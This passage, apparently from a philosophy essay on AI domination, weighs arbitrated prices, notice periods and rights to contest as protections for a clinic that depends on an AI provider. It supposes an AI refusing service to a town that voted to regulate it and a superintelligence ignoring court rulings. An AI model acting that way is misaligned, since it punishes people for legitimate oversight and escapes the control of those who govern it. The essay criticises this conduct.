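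Independent arbitrators could also set the price, as they do under Lloyd's Open Form. They might start from 70, which the clinic accepted when it could still refuse. The provider would no longer control the price but could still leave, so it would also need a duty to continue for as long as the price covered its costs. The arbitrators would have some power over the clinic too, so the clinic would need a say in their rules or a way to appeal. Price control also does little to stop the provider from making other demands, such as access to patients' data or silence about its mistakes.

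A right to contest the terms covers all of these. Pettit, whom Sparrow quotes, thinks a decision may stop being arbitrary if the people it affects can effectively contest it. Hamilton adopts Sparks and Jayaram's proposal that people should be able to appeal an algorithm's decision to another automated system or a human authority. Hamilton also wants international bodies that could hear such disputes, because the largest technology firms operate across borders.

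An appeal would do little for the clinic if the provider could cut off the service before the appeal was decided, or if the provider ran the appeals system itself. With protections against both, a right to contest a refusal has an advantage over a flat duty to serve everyone. The AI could still refuse to make weapons for a massacre, because an independent judge would accept its reason, but it would have no such reason for refusing to serve a town that had voted to regulate it.

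Notice periods, price controls and appeals work only if somebody can enforce them. A court can fine a firm or seize its assets, but it could do neither to the kind of superintelligence Sparrow describes. Such a system would obey a ruling only if it chose to or if its design left it no choice. Maas argues that developers should "design for non-domination", but that technical changes, such as making a system more explainable, aren't enough without changes to law and economic institutions.

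Independent rival providers and trained people would protect the clinic even if no court could control its current provider, but only if they are available when the clinic needs them. Training a new record keeper is much easier while someone at the clinic still knows how to do the job.
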